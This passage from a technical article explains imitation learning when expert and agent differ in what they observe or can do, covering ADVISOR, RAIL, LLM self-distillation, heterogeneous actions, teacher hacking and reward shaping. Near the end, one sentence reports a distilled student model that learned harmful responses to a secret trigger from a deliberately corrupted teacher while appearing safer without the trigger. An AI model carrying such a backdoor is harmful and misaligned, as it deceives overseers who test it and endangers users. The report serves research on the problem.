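In the second row, the demonstrations show both doors being opened from the same view, so opening either one earns 1, but they never include the view through a keyhole. In the third row, guessing matches the expert's action half the time, while looking never matches it. Only closed-loop training gives the agent a reason to look, because after looking it can match the expert every time. The reward rule then needs the prize's location as input, which usually means training in a simulator.

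Even that doesn't help if the agent has no way to find out what the expert knows. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a task with several doors. In a version with four, the first door has a reward of 1 behind it but opens only with a code, which the agent must learn by trial and error. One of the other three hides a reward of 2 and the remaining two hide −2, and their positions change in every episode. The expert knows the positions and always collects the 2. The agent's best policy is to learn the code and earn 1. An imitator instead opens one of the other three doors at random, because that matches the expert's choice a third of the time and entering the code never does. It loses 0.67 on average.

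Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the imitation gap. They prove that, for each observation, the best clone averages the expert's action probabilities over all the states that produce that observation. More demonstrations therefore don't close the gap.

Averaging can slow the agent down even when no single guess does harm. In another of their examples, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The expert walks straight to the goal. The agent can't see that far, so when it clones the expert, it steps left or right at random until it sees an end. If each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead, it takes 91 steps on average to reach the goal, compared with 19 if it picks a direction and turns back when necessary.

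### Weighting imitation state by state

The remedy of Weihs and colleagues, ADVISOR, combines imitation with reinforcement learning on the task's own reward. It minimises

w(s) × imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) × reinforcement learning loss, with w(s) = exp(−α d(s))

Here d(s) is the KL divergence between the expert's policy and an auxiliary policy. The auxiliary policy is an extra output of the agent's network and is trained only by imitation. If the expert always takes one action in s and the auxiliary policy gives that action a probability of p, the weight is p^α. With α = 4, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.96, and a probability of 1/3, as in the door example, gives 0.01. The agent therefore copies the expert where its own observations let it predict the expert's action, and otherwise learns from the task reward.

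The table gives results for five of the thirteen tasks. The first three columns show average rewards, with a maximum of 1 in lava crossing, and the last two show success rates. The faulty expert in the third column recommends random actions near the goal.

| Training | Doors | Lava crossing | Lava crossing, faulty expert | Navigating to a point | Navigating to an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
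| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 79.0% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 76.7% | 13.6% |
| Both, without adaptive weights | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 78.2% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 88.2% | 29.9% |

ADVISOR's lead is largest on the door task, which Weihs and colleagues designed to expose the imitation gap. In ordinary lava crossing, it barely improves on simpler combinations. In object navigation, plain reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead, although ADVISOR led 22.7% to 11.1% after a tenth of the training.

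### Choosing a better expert to copy

If the expert is a trained program, its designers can change what it learns. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) trains the expert to use only information that the agent can also obtain. Two encoders, one for the expert's observations and one for the agent's, learn to give matching outputs for the same state and different outputs for different states. The expert learns its policy from these outputs, and the agent later uses the same policy with its own encoder.

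One of their tests uses a grid with hidden obstacles. The expert sees all the neighbouring cells and never needs to turn, while the agent sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to look around. The table gives the agent's success rates on this grid and on a three-dimensional navigation task.

| Training | Grid with obstacles | 3D navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.12 | 0.28 |
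| DAgger | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning with an imitation term | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Adding an imitation term took performance on the grid from perfect to complete failure. Mammadov and colleagues tested this method with only one target for how far the agent could depart from the expert, so a looser target might have done less damage. When they gave the agent the same information as the expert, all the imitation methods matched or approached the expert's performance, which supports the view that the imitation gap caused the failure.

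RAIL works only if the expert's reward doesn't train the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let the reward train them, the expert's private information leaked into the shared outputs and success on the grid fell to 0.18. The method also needs paired observations of the same states and control over the expert's training, so it can't fix existing human demonstrations.

A small gap between what the expert and the agent can observe may not matter. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to walk using only camera images, with experts that knew the exact state. Without random disturbances, copying the expert with DAgger matched or beat reinforcement learning and took less time, because a few successive images reveal most of the state. Reinforcement learning gained the advantage as the researchers added more noise to the motors. At a given noise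 level, the best expert to copy was one trained with more noise than the agent would face. Such an expert probably reacts less sharply to small differences in state that the agent can't see.

### Language models that have seen the answer

The same gap occurs when a language model learns from a copy of itself that has the solution in its prompt. In this method, called self-distillation, the model writes an answer and learns to match the copy's probabilities for each token.

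The informed copy is better at the task. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), it reached the right answer from 77% of failed partial solutions, compared with 37% for the uninformed model. But its reasoning reads as if it already knew the answer. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "maybe" in answers to 100 mathematics problems. When the model could see the full solution, the average fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per answer, and the answers were about a seventh as long.

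Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 800 correct answers. Its AIME24 score fell from 54.8% to 51.0% when the answers came from a model without the solution, and to 20.2% when they came from a model with the solution. Self-distillation on the model's own answers also cut the AIME24 score, by about 40%, while outcome rewards raised it slightly. To test whether losing expressions of doubt was part of the cause, they penalised those words during training with outcome rewards, and performance fell again, though by less.

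Self-distillation did help in chemistry, where the training and test questions came from the same six problem types. A model probably needs to check its reasoning less on familiar problems. Showing the informed copy only the written solution, without the long reasoning behind it, reduced the harm in mathematics but didn't remove it. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, likewise attributes the harm to the kind of information the copy receives rather than to self-distillation itself.

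Larger models may also have less to gain from an informed guide. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), letting the informed copy choose how to continue after an error raised success from 57.4% to 63.1% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but success fell from 80.5% to 79.3% for a model with 8 billion.

### When the agent and the expert have different actions

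Suppose the expert can move up, down, left and right on a grid, while the agent can also move diagonally. To reach a goal three cells up and three to the right, the expert takes six steps and the agent needs only three. An indicator reward is zero for diagonal moves, so the agent learns the slower route. If the roles are reversed, the agent can't match any of the expert's diagonal moves. Rewarding demonstrated states instead of actions helps here, because the agent can still pass through every cell on the expert's route.

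Żołna, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, tested all 16 pairings of four styles of movement, including those of a chess king and knight. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, which was too little to learn from alone. It also received an imitation reward from a classifier that compared its states with the expert's.

The best states to compare depended on the pairing of agent and expert. When the two had no moves in common, comparing consecutive states never produced a success rate above 5%, because a single step was enough to tell the agent from the expert. Comparing states further apart worked much better, because agents with different moves can still follow similar routes.

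The imitation reward starts with a weight of 1 and applies in each episode with a probability of 1 minus the current success rate, so it fades as the agent succeeds more often. An extra input shows whether the reward is active, so the agent can learn to behave differently when it isn't. Fading consistently improved the results. Agents with more moves than the expert reached the goal in about 15% fewer steps with fading. In a three-dimensional game, fading cut steps by about 10% when the agent had the same controls as the expert, and by up to 50% when it could turn only to the right.

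Fading the imitation reward can't help if that reward never leads to success, because it fades only as the success rate rises. At a success rate of 5%, the imitation reward still applies in 95% of episodes. This explains why fading didn't help the agents that compared consecutive states and shared no moves with the expert.

### When no available policy equals the expert

An agent may have the same actions as the expert but lack the skill to carry out its plan. For example, an expert might cross a river on a narrow beam in ten steps, while the agent has a 10% chance of slipping off at each step. The route over a bridge further away is longer but safe. If every demonstrated step earns a reward of 1, the agent's expected total reward is 6.5 on the beam and 0 on the bridge, so it learns to take the beam, although it gets across only 35% of the time.

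*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which none of the agent's possible policies equals the expert's. It shows that without further assumptions, the number of queries needed to learn a good policy can grow like 2^H, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a 20-step task, that is about a million queries. This holds even if the agent can ask the expert how good any action is.

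They then assume that in the expert's states, the agent's available policies can achieve nearly as much improvement as free choice of action would allow. If the average shortfall per step is at most ε, it adds at most Hε to the final loss, a bound that grows linearly with the task length H. Other errors, such as those from imperfect training, add to this loss. The result applies to their algorithm, which learns its reward, not to fixed agreement rewards.

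Some imitation methods save time by starting practice episodes in states from the expert's demonstrations. This is wasteful if the agent can't reach those states by itself. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead started episodes in states visited by a policy that the agent could carry out. Of the methods that used practice, only theirs solved a maze where a barrier blocked the expert's route. However, the starting states came from the best policy available to the agent, so someone had already solved the task under the agent's limitations. Weaker recordings from a similar robot would be a more realistic source.

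### When the expert makes mistakes

Suppose the agent in the chain from the first section could jump straight from s1 to end, but the expert doesn't know this. With γ = 0.9, jumping gives a true return of 1, while the expert's three steps give 0.81. The indicator reward gives 2.71 for the expert's route and nothing for jumping, so a perfect imitator gets a true return of only 0.81.

Random slips are easier to correct than consistent errors. Suppose the expert takes the wrong action on 10% of steps, and any wrong action ruins a ten-step task. The expert then succeeds 35% of the time. An indicator reward based on the whole set of demonstrations gives 1 to every demonstrated action, including the slips. If the reward instead compares each action with one recorded action, the usual action gets 0.9 on average and the slip gets 0.1. The policy that maximises this reward never slips, so it always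 succeeds. However, favouring the most common action can also make a model drop good alternatives.

Similarly, ADVISOR coped with the faulty expert in lava crossing because the auxiliary policy couldn't predict random advice, which reduced the weight on imitation. But if the expert had made the same mistake every time, the auxiliary policy would have learned to predict it, and ADVISOR would have copied it with nearly full weight.

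Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, measured what happens when a language model imitates an imperfect teacher. Their experiment used three models:

1. An oracle with 3 billion parameters stood for perfect behaviour.
2. A teacher with up to 800 million parameters learned from a limited number of the oracle's answers, such as 25,000 for summarising news articles.
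3. A student, usually smaller, started with the same kind of training and then learned to match the teacher's token probabilities on many more prompts (200,000 for summaries).

Tiapkin and colleagues trained the student for 50 passes over the data and measured its distance from the teacher and the oracle on unseen prompts. When the student trained on a fixed set of teacher answers, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. They call this teacher hacking. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the student kept improving at imitating the teacher even on unseen prompts.

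The rise disappeared when the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass, even though the teacher was just as imperfect, so repeating the same data was part of the cause. One to three passes over a fixed set were also safe. Using fewer prompts with more answers each made the problem worse, but adding answers while keeping all the prompts reduced it. One warning sign that doesn't require an oracle was that the distance from the teacher no longer fell at the steady rate seen with new answers.

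These results come from supervised matching of probabilities and don't directly test agreement rewards. They also don't show that new data corrects the teacher's errors, since a perfect copy of the teacher would be just as far from the oracle. Some errors can also stay hidden. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student that learned harmful responses to a secret trigger from a deliberately corrupted teacher, even though it more often refused harmful requests when the trigger was absent.

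### Adding an outcome reward

An outcome reward can correct all three problems if the agent sometimes succeeds. Rewarding agreement with the expert is still useful for guiding the agent to its first successes, which is a reason to combine the two rewards. Suppose the agent makes a single decision in which the expert's action succeeds 60% of the time and another action succeeds 90% of the time. Success earns a reward of 1 and agreement earns λ.

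| Combination | Expert's action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward alone | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Fixed sum, λ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Fixed sum, λ = 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| λ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as success rises | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| λ starts at 1 and shrinks as success rises | 1.0 | 0.9 |

**A fixed sum** needs only a weight, λ, but the wrong weight changes which action is best. In this example, the limit on λ is 0.3. If the agent could earn λ at each of 20 steps by following the expert, the limit would be 0.3/20, or 0.015. The safe weight depends on how much better the alternatives are, which nobody knows before training.

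**Fading** needs an estimate of the success rate. The last two rows multiply λ by 0.4, which is 1 minus the 60% success rate of an agent that copies the expert. Starting from 0.5, the bonus falls to 0.2 and the better action gets the higher reward. Starting from 1, it falls only to 0.4, so the agent keeps copying the expert, its success rate stays at 60% and the bonus never shrinks further. Switching the bonus on and off at random, as Żołna and colleagues do, avoids this problem. The agent can learn the better action in episodes without the bonus, which raises the success rate and makes such episodes more common. In use, the bonus is always off, so the agent succeeds 90% of the time.

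**Training in sequence**, first on agreement with the expert and then on outcomes, requires no weight to balance the two rewards. It worked for the language models trained on step matching and then on outcome rewards. But the policy must still try alternatives after the first stage. In the door task, an imitator learns to avoid the first door, so it would have to enter the whole code by chance before the outcome reward could help. Weihs and colleagues point out that starting without imitation would be better in this task.

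**Potential-based shaping** leaves the best policy unchanged. It needs a score Φ(s) for every state, for example one that rises along the demonstrated path, with a value of 0 at the end. Each step then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the chain, let Φ be 1, 2 and 3 in s1, s2 and s3, and 0 in u and end. With γ = 0.9, the three forward steps earn 0.8, 0.7 and −3, which gives a discounted sum of −1. Every other route from s1 also adds up to −1, including a detour through u or an endless loop, because the score added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it. The shaping reward therefore guides the agent early on without adding more value to one route than to another.

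The indicator reward doesn't have this property, since the agent keeps the 1 it earns for each match. The guarantee also means that shaping can only speed up learning, so it is useless without an outcome reward. Shaping has no effect on methods such as GRPO when they compare only the total rewards of whole attempts from the same start, because it adds the same amount to every attempt.
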